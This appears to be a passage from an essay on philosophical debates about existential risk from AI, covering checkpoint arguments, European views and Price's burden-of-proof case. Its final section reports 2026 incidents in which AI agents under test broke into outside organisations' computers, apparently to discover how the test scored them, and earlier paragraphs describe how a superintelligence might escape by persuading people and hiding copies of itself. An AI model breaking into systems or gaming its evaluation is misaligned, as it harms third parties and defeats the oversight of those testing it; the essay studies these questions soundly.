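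Their main objection is that we may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also consider whether every disaster would involve a failing. Several research groups might each do harmless work whose results are dangerous only in combination. A defender can call this a failure to coordinate. But if she counts every such case as human frailty, then every failure of technology is due to human frailty, and her argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

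The other argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop. Steven Pinker advises simply not building an unstoppable doomsday computer. A 2023 essay in *Noema* adds that a superintelligence would need us to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep us alive until the whole economy ran without people. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

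Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work after someone has built a superintelligence, because the system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hide copies of itself. They find the checkpoint before it is built more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. No leading company joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

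Their treatment of the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including escaping. They conclude from this that it would escape. This is a fair argument against Schmidt if he grants that such a machine exists. But it has little bearing on the systems that would come before a superintelligence, which might be good at hacking but bad at hiding, so that people could catch them and learn from them.

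### Europeans who accept the danger

Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at roughly Ord's figure of 10%, and insists that his argument doesn't multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He doesn't need such an argument, because if Greaves and MacAskill are right about what money can achieve, a 10% risk makes spending on AI safety about 32 times better than spending on bednets, even if only the people alive now count.

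The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger co-signed an early warning about AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper for a foundation of effective altruists. According to the paper, risks of this magnitude deserve to be taken very seriously even if they are improbable, which is close to expected-value reasoning. Yet Moreno later drew on Adriano Mannino, the paper's first author, in her case against adding up people's claims, so one can take the danger seriously without accepting that kind of calculation. Metzinger has since given more attention to a different danger, that conscious machines might suffer. In 2021 he proposed a ban until 2050 on research that might create them.

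Simon Friederich of Groningen fears AI that obeys its operators as well as AI that doesn't. In a 2023 article he argues that an AI that always did what its operators wanted would give them so much power that someone would almost certainly abuse it eventually, possibly causing extinction or a permanent dystopia. Critics of Silicon Valley who think the problem is the people who own AI could agree with most of this.

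Even critics of transhumanism have listened to warnings about AI. Reinhard Heil, who with Coenen accused transhumanists of treating human beings as mere means, interviewed the German novelist and activist Karl von Wendt about whether AI could get out of control and endanger all of humanity.

### Missing evidence and the incidents of 2026

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* called for people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion. In Profil's *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), the Viennese information-systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann calls some effects of AI apocalyptic but doesn't believe that computers will soon wipe out humanity. She says she might be less sceptical if one of the prominent people warning of this had explained or justified his claims.

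The philosopher Huw Price, who has worked in Cambridge and Bonn, thinks the burden of proof lies with those who would ignore a possible disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse the disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we may ignore it. An emergency department accepts many false alarms so that it misses as few heart attacks as possible. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that the cold might make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed at a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in a hundred.

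Price suggests that we should require AI to be at least as safe as commercial flights, which he says have about one serious accident per ten million flights. Some leading researchers think the danger from AI is far greater, so anyone who dismisses it must be almost certain that these researchers are wrong. He says that *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to be that certain.

Price's argument rests on the eight billion people alive now and the biosphere, so it needs no estimate of future generations. It gives us a reason to take the danger seriously and to investigate it, but it doesn't establish how much to spend, or what to do if the precautions carry risks too. And Spiekermann's request is reasonable whoever has the burden of proof, because anyone who says a danger is large should be able to say why.

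More evidence of the danger emerged in 2026, when leading AI developers disclosed that systems they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computers. In one case, many AI agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had asked for, apparently to find out how the test scored them. People discovered and stopped the break-ins, and developers paused some of their training.

Loss of control no longer exists only in thought experiments. The incidents also bear on Müller and Cannon's question of how a machine that merely pursues a given goal could ever step outside the game. These systems had a test to pass, and they looked for ways outside the test to pass it. They considered a much wider range of means without questioning the end. They could probably also have explained, if asked, why it is wrong to break into other people's computers, which makes Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o less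 reassuring.

But breaking into a company is far short of overpowering humanity. In Thorstad's terms, the incidents are evidence that AI systems will pursue access and information by forbidden means, but not that they would accept the subjection of humanity to get them. A defender of the argument from human frailty could also fairly point out that some of the break-ins happened because people had set up the tests badly. A handful of break-ins gives someone who had put the probability of extinction at 5% a reason to raise it, but doesn't show by how much.

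Both sides of the argument about checkpoints can also cite these incidents. People noticed and turned the systems off, as Schmidt expected, and at least one company paused training, which no leading company had done in 2023. But they acted only after the systems had got out. A more capable system might be harder to notice, and a company under more pressure from its rivals might be slower to stop.

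Torres, Moreno and Riedener could take the incidents as seriously as any longtermist does and still keep all their objections, because the incidents have no bearing on how many people will live in the next billion years or on whether the value of those lives can be added together.
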